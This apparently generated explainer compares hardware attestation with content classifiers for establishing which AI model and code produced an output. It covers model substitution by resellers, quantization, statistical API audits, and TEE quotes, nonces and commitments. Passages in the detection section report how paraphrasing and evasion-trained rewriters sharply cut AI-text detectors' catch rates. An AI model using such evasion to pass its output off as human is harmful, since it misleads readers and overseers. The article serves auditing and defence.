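# Hardware attestation as evidence of which AI model and code produced an output

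## What is the difference between attesting an output and judging it?

Hardware attestation is a way to check what software a computer has loaded by relying on its chips instead of its owner. The hardware records a fingerprint of the software and signs the record with a secret key that the chip's maker has certified, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Computers have used versions of this since the 2000s to check that they started up with the right software. Since 2023 it has also covered the kind of graphics processors that run large AI models, so a company selling AI answers can offer evidence of the model and code behind them. A content-based classifier is a program that instead infers an output's origin or safety from the output alone.

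Suppose a hospital pays a company for answers from Qwen3.8-27B. This is an open-weight language model, so anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Many companies sell access to it, and *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing study from the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, covered 21 such services. A doctor types in a question about a drug dose, the company runs the model (a step engineers call inference), and a paragraph comes back. The hospital might want to know whether an AI wrote the paragraph, which model wrote it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it is true and safe to act on.

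The hospital has little doubt about whether an AI wrote the paragraph, but a teacher or a newspaper editor would be unsure. A classifier can give an estimate for any text, with some rate of error. Attestation can show that a model generated the paragraph if a valid signed statement covers it and the attested code signs only what the model generates. The lack of such a statement doesn't show that a person wrote it.

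Attestation is best suited to identifying which model produced an output, because the signed record can identify the exact weights, while a classifier has to guess from style. Attestation can also expose changes to the answer if the signature covers the answer's text as well as the machine's state. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) includes the answer's return to the user among the points where someone could tamper with an AI system. A classifier is little help in detecting such tampering, because changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" doesn't change the paragraph's style.

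Attestation does not directly show that an output is true or safe. A genuine model on genuine hardware can still give the wrong drug dose. Some classifiers screen text for harmful content, but checking the dose takes a pharmacist or a reference book. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of AI-written reports about software flaws, goes further and argues that origin is the wrong thing to look for, because a hurried human analyst can write an equally hollow report and an AI-assisted analysis that passes formal verification is useful whatever its source.

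That argument is strong where the reader can check the claim. A doctor often can't check every answer and relies on earlier tests of the model, which apply only if the same model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on medical exam questions through Google's own service and through three unofficial resellers. Accuracy was 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A hospital that had tested the model through Google but bought it through one of these resellers would have relied on test results that didn't apply to the service it was using.

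### Who might cheat

The most obvious party to suspect is the model provider, the company that sells answers under the model's name. Serving a different or cheaper model than the advertised one is called model substitution, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the motives. A provider might replace a model of 405 billion weights with one of 70 billion from the same family to save money on hardware, or send requests to a less busy variant when demand is high. The second may be well meant, but the customer still doesn't get the model it paid for.

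Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing answers from 24 reseller endpoints with the characteristic patterns, or fingerprints, of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the check. They caution that fingerprints are probabilistic and that a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which model was running. These resellers are also an extreme group, since 15 of the 17 that the team identified belonged to individuals with no transparent identity. A hospital buying from a registered company presumably runs a smaller risk.

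A subtler substitution is to run a quantized version of the same model, with its weights stored at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects the public measurements for models of 9 to 20 billion weights. At 4 bits, a model of 14 billion weights shrinks from about 28 GB to about 10 GB and can answer a single user up to about twice as fast. In the one test with 256 simultaneous requests, the speed gain almost disappeared. Scores fell by about one point on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and by as much as four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

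Other measurements look worse. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial AI services, compared 19 endpoints for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The six that their providers labelled as 8-bit or "Turbo" scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another. The benchmark compared whole services, so other choices in how the companies ran the model may explain part of these gaps. *HindsightBench* (2026) held the weights fixed and varied only the precision. Oddly, the 4-bit copy behaved like the 8-bit reference, while the 16-bit version failed the study's stability test. A seller's claim to run "the same model" is therefore vague unless the seller also states the precision.

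Quantizing a model is common and often sensible, but it becomes substitution when a provider sells the smaller copy as the original. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "the cost-relevant same-weights cheat". *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French state website where the public compares chatbots. The site aims to offer full-precision or high-quality quantized models, but the paper warns that some suppliers may serve lower-precision versions without explicit disclosure. Reading the answers does little to reveal the switch, since the text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to separate four models from their 8-bit copies did no better than chance.

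Parties other than the provider could also misrepresent how an output was produced. The operator, who runs the machine, may be a cloud company that rents it to the provider. An operator could swap the model or, in an example from *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026), modify the machine to disable a safety filter. An agent developer builds software that uses a model to take actions, such as ordering drugs for the hospital pharmacy, and might falsely claim that the agent runs an approved model under approved rules. Finally, anyone reposting the output could copy the doctor's paragraph into a leaflet, change a number, and attribute the result to a better model or to a human specialist.

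Apart from the reposter, these parties often own or control the machine that produced the answer. Computer security usually helps an owner keep strangers out, but here the owner is under suspicion. Bursell gives the example of a colleague, Phil, who agrees to run a program in a protected environment and then says he has. If Bursell trusted Phil's word, he would not have needed the protected environment. Sokolov makes the same point about the signed logs that AI agents keep of their own actions: "the witness is also the suspect". Such a log is like one written by an aircraft's crew about their own flight. An investigator would rather have the flight recorder, because the manufacturer sealed it and the crew cannot edit it.

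### The parts of a sealed recorder

The AI equivalent uses four technologies. The first is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. For example, according to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a single byte or many gigabytes, and changing one bit of the input produces a radically different result. The definition in *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US standards agency NIST, also requires that it be computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. The 28 GB of weights in Kadvani and colleagues' example therefore reduce to 32 bytes that serve as a fingerprint of the file. A quantized copy is a different file with an unrelated hash, so comparing hashes detects the substitution that the classifiers missed. The comparison doesn't show how much the change matters, though, because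 one flipped bit and a wholly different model both produce a mismatch. When hardware records such a hash of the software or data it has loaded, the record is called a measurement.

A digital signature protects the measurement. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to make one. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the signature provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that it has not changed since. The recipient can also show the signature to someone else as evidence. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer cannot easily repudiate it later, which would matter to the hospital in a dispute over a dose.

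A signature is of little use if the reader does not know whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder, and certificates can be linked in a chain. NIST's *Certificate Chain* describes a list in which the holder of each certificate issued the one before it, ending at a root authority that the reader already trusts. For attestation, the root belongs to a chip maker such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The measurement leaves the machine in a signed report called a quote, and the party that checks it against the expected value is called the verifier.

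The last piece is a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a processor meant to keep its code and data out of reach of the machine's operator. The definition in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, requires that unauthorized parties cannot read or change the data in use there, or change the code. The Consortium counts system administrators and the infrastructure's owner as unauthorized.

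It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which need long or invasive access to a chip, from the threats the technology should be expected to stop. But a chip's owner has all the access and time such an attack needs, and researchers have extracted secret keys from several of these chips. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that the technology is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. Cai and colleagues write that a TEE shifts the customer's trust from the honesty of the provider to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. That may be a good trade for the hospital, since Intel has no stake in which model answered the doctor.

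These parts took about twenty years to reach AI. In 2003 computer companies formed the Trusted Computing Group, which standardized the trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that stores hashes of the software a computer starts up with and can sign them. A TPM cannot run programs of the user's choosing, so it could provide evidence of how a machine started up but could not protect a running model. In 2015 Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) moved the protected area into the main processor. Its early uses included copy protection for films on desktop computers, where the PC's owner was the adversary. The free-software activist Richard Stallman derided the whole family of technology as "treacherous computing" for that reason. The hospital wants the same kind of protection, but against the AI company instead of the PC's owner.

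SGX at first protected only 128 MB of memory, less than a hundredth of what a 28 GB model needs. AMD's SEV, from 2016, and Intel's TDX, from 2023, extended protection to a confidential virtual machine, a complete software-defined computer inside a TEE. Graphics processors gained protection last, with early access on NVIDIA's H100 chip in July 2023 and general access in April 2024, according to the company's *Confidential Compute* page. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also covers the newer Blackwell generation.

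### What a missing attestation means

A valid attestation that covers the doctor's paragraph is positive evidence about that paragraph. Statistical audits of AI services judge many answers together. *API-TAIL* considers providers who answer perhaps one request in ten with a cheaper model, which is "invisible in any single response". Its main test therefore collects 200 answers and judges the service as a whole. The test also has to allow for honest providers, who change the randomness of the answers or add hidden instructions without documenting either. A hospital could learn from such an audit that its supplier cheats and still not know whether the cheaper model wrote the doctor's paragraph.

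A missing attestation is not evidence of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. A person writing a letter attaches none, and neither does an AI service that has not set up the hardware. Anyone who pastes the paragraph into an email can also omit the signed statement. If the hospital's contract requires an attestation with every answer, the hospital can conclude that the company broke the contract, but not who or what wrote the paragraph.

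Sokolov tested failed attestations on a software imitation of a TPM, which can demonstrate the procedure but not the security of real hardware. When the recorded model fingerprint differed from the expected one, the result was "Contested", which is evidence that something other than the claimed model was loaded and should alarm the hospital. When Sokolov replayed an old quote, the result was "Expired", which leaves the machine's current state unknown, so the hospital should ask for a fresh quote. With no quote at all, the hospital has only the text to go on, and a classifier then has an advantage because it works without the cooperation of whoever produced the text.

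## How much can the output alone reveal about its source?

Without an attestation, the hospital can still try to determine whether a person or a machine wrote the doctor's paragraph and, if it was a machine, which model. Commercial detectors now distinguish human from machine writing well for ordinary prose, though they work much less well on images. Identifying the model is fairly easy when the candidates come from different companies, but nearly impossible when the hospital has to tell the right model from a quantized copy of it.

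### Human or machine

One of the two main kinds of text detector, the likelihood-based detector, runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable each word is. Language models write by choosing among likely next words, so their text tends to be more predictable than a person's. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest version, which averages the log probability that Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, assigns to each word. A high average suggests that AI wrote the text. A refinement called Binoculars scores the text with two related models and compares the results, which helps because text on some subjects is predictable whoever writes it.

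A trained detector is a neural network that learns from examples to distinguish human texts from AI texts. The developer of Pangram, a commercial detector, pairs human texts with AI texts that closely match them, presumably so that the network learns style and ignores topic. It is hard to tell whether some products are trained detectors. The research group Epoch AI describes GPTZero, another commercial detector, as relying on how surprising the words are and how much the surprise varies, while the peer-review study describes it as a neural classifier.

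A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags as AI, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured both rates for three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and one open-source program, on material ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. The open-source program wrongly flagged up to 78% of the human texts in some genres. Pangram's error rates were almost zero on medium and long passages, according to the technology news site The Decoder. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts, but they struggled with very short ones and with AI text that "humanizer" tools had rewritten to pass as human.

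Those tests used models that are now old. Epoch AI repeated the exercise with the June 2026 versions of the same three products. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, published before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages under two conditions. In one, the model received only a short request, such as one for a story about a lost dog. In the other, it saw five passages by one of the authors and had to imitate that author's style.

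| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Newer models have apparently not made plain AI prose harder to detect. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on plain text from recent frontier models. The detectors did much worse when models were asked for imitations, missing 10% to 18% overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict, and counting those as catches would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%. Still, the hospital's paragraph on drug doses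 is closer to scientific writing than to fiction, so it belongs to the genre where the detectors did worst.

A user can also rewrite the model's text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine research detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. After one pass through a paraphrasing program, all nine caught fewer AI texts. The detection rate fell from 74% to 68% for the detector Binoculars and from 41% to 18% for Lastde. But five of the nine improved on another common measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one. Someone who has to act on a verdict needs the first measure, because it uses a fixed cutoff.

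That paraphraser dates from 2023 and its designers did not build it to beat these detectors. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 program trained for evasion that cut the average catch rate to 0.1% at the same cutoff. In their own tests, a light edit that kept the text's meaning reduced Binoculars' catch rate to 30%. The edit hardly affected the study's two detectors trained on examples, but they had caught fewer than a quarter of the AI texts before it.

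Altering text can also make detectors mistake human writing for AI output. Shill and Nandi applied the same changes to human documents, and some changes that readers could not see caused one detector to flag 98% of them. Cleaning the text first brought the rate back to 1%. Cleaning could not fix the errors caused by short length. A detector called RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, which is longer than many chat replies. The commercial products also lose accuracy below 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

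Much writing is now partly human and partly AI, so a yes-or-no verdict describes it poorly. Some peer-review rules let scientists use a model to polish a review but not to write one. The peer-review study concludes that nobody can currently enforce that distinction.

### Pictures and voices

Image detectors have kept up less well. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 and matched them with an equal number of real images. They tested 15 published detectors as released, and most scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. The detectors typically failed by labeling nearly every image real. AIDE, for example, accepted 99.3% of the real images but caught only 0.1% of the generated ones.

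Retraining on a small part of the new collection raised AIDE to 87.1%, and the team's own detector reached 88.5%. The traces are therefore still there, but a detector must be trained on examples from the current generators to find them. The 88.5% figure may overstate how well the method works, since the training and test images came from the same 26 generators.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder and more realistic sample of 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for news claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialized visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One detector's accuracy, counting AI images and photographs equally, had averaged 95% on eight other benchmarks but was 61% here. Detection is hard partly because many fakes are small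 edits. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from an otherwise authentic photograph to show that a fire hazard was gone.

General-purpose AI models that accept images did better than the specialized detectors. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. These models can use knowledge of the world as well as traces in the pixels. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the actual wildfire, while GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture as consistent with a real fire. Surrounding text also helps. On 126 images that came inside a post or collage, GPT-5.6-sol's catch rate fell from 62% to 34% when the researchers cropped out everything but the picture. When a general model flags a fake, its verdict may therefore depend little on the image itself.

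Fewer public figures exist for audio, and they come largely from companies that sell detectors. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper, cites an October 2026 benchmark post by Podonos whose headline reports that 13 systems "clear 95%". That percentage is hard to use without knowing how often each system labels real speech as fake.

### How often a flag is right

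The probability that a flagged text is AI-made depends not only on the detector's error rates but also on the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-made. If p is the base rate, t the share of AI texts that the detector catches, and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of AI texts, wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and checks 100,000 documents. If 5% of the documents are AI-made, it correctly flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI texts and wrongly flags 950 of the 95,000 human ones, so about 83% of its flags are right. If only 0.5% are AI-made, the same detector correctly flags 475 texts and wrongly flags 995, so only about 32% of its flags are right.

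When the base rate is low, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but a detector with a true f of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. At that rate, 44% of the flags in the second case would be correct, compared with 83% if f were 0.1%. The best commercial detectors may well reach 0.1%, but establishing that with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 3,000 human passages without a single error.

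### Which model answered?

Models from different families have recognizable styles. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier identified the right model about 98% of the time across families, and about 80% of the time when separating larger and smaller models in one series. The classifiers described earlier that failed to recognize 8-bit copies were of the same kind. Cai and colleagues trained them on 10,000 answers from each version, but their accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance, and varied only from 48.7% to 51.7% across four text encoders.

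Asking the model for its name does not help much either. Cai and colleagues asked several models and their 8-bit copies identity questions 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name and a developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind". They answered questions about size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a different name, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

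Exam scores were hardly more informative. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU knowledge exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider could also recognize well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

These methods all try to recognize a model from features of its answers. Another approach is to give the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. They score the similarity of two answers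 by counting the positions at which both have the same token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step).

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same model. To judge whether 6 is more than luck, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times, recalculates the discrepancy each time, and checks how often it is at least 6.

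In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the altered models, including quantized models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical marks in their output). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost at most a dollar, and eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released.

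A failed test does not show why the service differs. The cause could be quantization, a watermark or a programming mistake, and only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect the answers. Some differences were large. The output of one company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model. Liang co-founded one of the audited companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

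Cai and colleagues found that this test's power stayed below 20% against 8-bit copies of smaller models. It did better on 70-billion-weight models, but when the copy answered only one request in five, the test did no better than chance. The test also depends on the provider not noticing the audit, and ten identical requests in a row are fairly conspicuous.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that looks like ordinary traffic. The auditor sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model. The trusted copy then scores all 101 answers by how far down its list of likely next tokens each chosen token appears. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly, and a standard statistical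 test checks whether they do.

This rank-based test beat the older maximum mean discrepancy test in most of the team's comparisons, including all three 4-bit copies on ordinary chat prompts. It was also less sensitive to trivial differences in output. When the team audited a Mistral model on one commercial service, the older test raised an alarm every time because the service dropped a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the alarms mostly stopped. Neither test reliably caught 8-bit copies, and both need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. An auditor can download one for Llama, but for a closed model such as GPT-5 the best available reference is the developer's own service.

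### Honest services differ too

A useful audit must not flag innocent differences like the missing space, or honest providers' undocumented settings, such as temperature (the randomness of the answers) or a penalty on repetition. *API-TAIL*, from October 2026, makes this a formal requirement by counting an audit as valid only if it flags each honest service at most 10% of the time.

Honest settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising under the claimed model, while occasional substitution adds a few very surprising ones. The auditor scores 200 answers with a trusted copy of that model and finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which cancels most of the effect of honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still exceed the expected level of surprise by more than three standard deviations. Simulations of 16 to 19 honest configurations set the limit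 at five to eight such answers, depending on the model and the type of request.

On 26 services that the team classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. But when the team's configurations left out settings that discourage repetition, the audit of short answers flagged the official service of Qwen's own developer 27% of the time.

When a cheaper model answered one request in ten, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and the median was 99%. The maximum mean discrepancy and the rank-based test, calibrated to tolerate the same legitimate variation, detected none of the substitutions in the settings where the team compared them. TokenRhythm adapted and ran those two tests itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

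*API-TAIL* also misses some substitutions. With long answers and default settings, it almost never detected that the claimed Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's platform. Power stayed at or below 7% even when the older model answered a quarter of 400 requests. Quantization is a more basic problem, because the test counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as honest configurations, and services running 4-bit weights passed on short answers. Accepting these configurations is reasonable for an auditor who wants to avoid accusing many services, but the hospital that paid for full precision could not use the test to find out whether it received it.

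Some services also return the probability that the model gave to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, since small changes to the weights shift them. But different chips and serving programs also shift them slightly, and a provider can stop returning them. Tests that rely on a shared random seed or the model's internal activations require even more cooperation from the provider.

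### What audits of resellers found

Despite their limits, these methods have detected what looks like large-scale substitution. The audit by Zhang and colleagues found failed fingerprint checks at 11 of 24 reseller endpoints and identified the models that the answers most resembled. Two of the three resellers they examined sold a "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One sold a "GPT-4o-mini" whose answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B. Two seemed to replace DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model. The researchers behind 187 academic papers had used one of 17 such services.

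Zhang and colleagues tested their tools on three honest endpoints and three substituting ones that they had built. The fingerprint method wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. For the maximum mean discrepancy test, those rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. Six endpoints are a small sample, but even if the true false-alarm rate were 10%, only two or three of 24 honest endpoints would be expected to fail, far fewer than the 11 that did. Substitution seems to be common among these resellers, so a flag is much more likely to be right here than in the example where 0.5% of the texts were AI-generated.

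Passing the fingerprint check is weaker evidence than failing it. The resellers' version of Gemini-2.5-flash did very badly on the medical exam, yet it passed the check at all three resellers. The resellers may have run the right model with bad settings, or the fingerprint may have missed a substitution. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know which. A hospital that relied on the fingerprint would have accepted the service in either case.

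A substitute can also pass for the original model on a test that doesn't distinguish the two. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on GPQA, close to the 44.6% scored by GPT-4o-mini, the model it apparently replaced. On a harder mathematics competition, it scored 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

Lin, Wan and colleagues audited ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through a single account (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). They asked each model the same 55 questions five times and trained classifiers on features such as whether the final answer was correct and the number of reasoning steps. When they bought access to GPT-5 from its developer, the classifier recognized 97% of the answers. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5, and the classifier recognized at least 89% of the answers from five of them, but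 only 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% from the other four.

Lin and colleagues conclude only that these gateways may be sending requests to other models. A gateway could also change the answers by shortening prompts or adding its own instructions, though it would have to alter the prompts heavily to explain 13%. A gateway may also use the right model and still overcharge. One whose GPT-4o answers passed 90% of the time charged 63% more than its published prices implied.

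### The case for judging content

None of these auditors needed the provider's permission. Lin and colleagues opened accounts like any other customer, and an *API-TAIL* audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. Attestation works only if the provider installs suitable hardware and agrees to share the evidence, and Cai and colleagues call adoption by providers the main obstacle. A reseller that swaps GPT-5 for a small open-weight model has good reason to refuse. Even if attestation becomes common, statistical audits will probably remain the main way to examine companies that don't adopt it.

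Content-based methods also work on unsigned material, which is most of what a teacher or newspaper editor receives. Someone who edits a photograph to hide a fire hazard will not attach a signed record of the software used. The detectors that Yu and colleagues tested missed most such fakes but caught some, whereas attestation would have had no record to check.

The strongest reason to examine an output's content is that any harm lies in the content. A program that scans the answer may detect a dangerous dose or instructions for a weapon, although it can make mistakes, while an attestation can't detect either.

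## How does a chip vouch for the model and code behind an answer?

For stronger evidence than a classifier can give, the hospital needs a signed record from the machine that wrote the doctor's paragraph. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, names the parties involved in making and checking such a record. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and reports a result, and the relying party uses that result to decide whether to trust the machine.

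In the running example, the company's server is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The hospital could act as its own verifier, but the evidence can be complex, and a 2026 draft among IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic for every relying party to appraise such evidence. The hospital would probably use a specialist firm or ready-made software. It should not use the company's own verifier, because it would then be trusting the company's word again.

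*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard format for the evidence, a token containing attested claims about a device's state and characteristics. The token can be encoded in JSON, a common text format, or CBOR, a compact binary format. The standard covers devices in general, such as smartphones and network equipment, so the hospital and the company would probably still have to agree on which claims about the AI model to include.

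### From the chip's key to the quote

Attestation begins with a key unique to one chip. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes a system that uses AI to summarize private WhatsApp messages and aims to keep even Meta from reading them. Each AMD processor in its servers contains a security processor with a unique secret. The security processor derives the attestation key from this secret and the version numbers of its firmware. So a firmware update produces a new key, and AMD's certificate for that key includes the corresponding patch level.

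AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. The WhatsApp app has the root key built in, so Meta doesn't have to tell it which root to trust. This chain gives the chip maker a lot of power. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who controlled the chip maker's certifying key could produce valid quotes for software that no chip had ever loaded.

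The next step is measured boot, in which the machine hashes its software as it starts up. In Meta's system, the security processor hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the startup options and a small initial file system. The result is the confidential virtual machine's measurement. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before startup continues. The main file system contains a program that checks every package loaded later. One measurement can therefore cover a large amount of software, because changing the main file system would require changing the hash stored in the initial one, which would change the measurement.

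Other systems keep a running hash in a protected register. Each time a component loads, the hardware replaces the register's value with Hash(old value, hash of the component). Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that loads early cannot erase the record of its loading.

The weights usually load after startup, and the program that runs the model has to hash them. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hash the weights once at startup and reuse the result for every answer. The program should hash the copy that is already in protected memory. If it hashed a file on an ordinary disk and read it again later, the operator could swap the file in between. Duddu and He take this precaution for users' data, and the same reasoning applies to weights.

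A quote that the server made on Monday would still have a valid signature on Friday, when the server might be running something else. The verifier therefore sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. Duddu and He write the quote as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where the chip signs with its attestation key. WhatsApp's system had no such number when the security firm Trail of Bits audited it in early 2025. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who had compromised a protected machine once could have reused its quote indefinitely. Meta now takes the nonce from the message with which the user's phone opens its encrypted connection.

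The phone then follows the certificates up to AMD's root key and verifies the quote's signature. It also confirms that the nonce is its own, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the measurement belongs to software that Meta has publicly registered. Finally, it checks that the quote covers the connection's public key, which shows that the key pair was created in the protected machine. If any check fails, the phone refuses to connect.

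### From the machine to the answer

If the hospital ran the same checks, it would know what the server had loaded when it produced the quote, but not whether that server generated the paragraph. The company could load the right model on a genuine chip, obtain a valid quote, and then answer the doctor with a cheaper model on another machine.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how to connect the quote to the answer, in work on proving that an AI agent ran a particular safety filter. A public program f takes an input x and, optionally, a secret s. It returns

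r = f(x, s)

Here x is the doctor's question and r is the paragraph. The hardware records the measurement m when it loads f. Once f has produced the paragraph, it computes a commitment to the question and the answer,

d = Hash(x, r)

and requests a quote that contains both m and d. The hospital checks the signature and compares m with the measurement it expects for f. It then computes Hash(x, r) from its own copies of the question and the paragraph and compares the result with d.

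All three checks are necessary. Without the signature check, the company could write the correct m and d into a file, since anyone can compute them. If the hospital didn't check m, the company could use a genuine chip to run a different program that requests a quote for text from any source. If the hospital didn't check d, the company could attach a genuine quote from the right program to a paragraph from somewhere else. When Jin and colleagues altered the program, the quote and the response in turn, the corresponding check failed every time.

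The check on d also depends on the check on m. The chip signs whatever value the program supplies as d, without testing whether it describes a real answer. The hospital can rely on d only because m identifies f, and f's public code shows that f computes d from the question it received and the answer it generated.

This scheme does not automatically identify the model. If the company supplies the weights as the secret s, neither m nor d covers them, so f could run with any weights. The program therefore has to hash the weights and include that hash in the signed data. Duddu and He's "proof of inference" does this with a signature over a single hash, computed from the hidden instructions given to the model, the attestations of the input and the weights, and the output. The company can keep its weights and instructions secret because the record contains only their hashes.

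A related technique, proof of execution, gives the hardware a larger role. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with ordinary remote attestation, which certifies what software a device has installed but not what the device computes afterwards. To get a proof of execution, the verifier sends a challenge and names a function. A trusted component of the device monitors the function as it runs, aborts if anything interferes, and issues a proof only if the function runs to completion after the challenge arrives. The proof covers the challenge, the function's code and entry point, its input and its output.

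A quote with d supports nearly the same conclusion in a different way. No separate component monitors f, so the hospital has to assume that nothing altered f between its measurement and the answer. Kiri and colleagues avoid part of that assumption, but on microcontrollers running small image classifiers. Their protection adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a run. Their results don't show that the same monitoring would work on a server running a model with 27 billion weights.

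Requesting a hardware quote for every answer is slow, so Duddu and He describe two shortcuts. In one, the program creates a signing key inside protected memory, the chip attests to that key once, and the program then signs each answer with it. This is much faster, but anyone who stole the key could sign false answers until it expired. In the full report of the Trail of Bits audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) recommend that certificates for a similar key in WhatsApp's system last about an hour.

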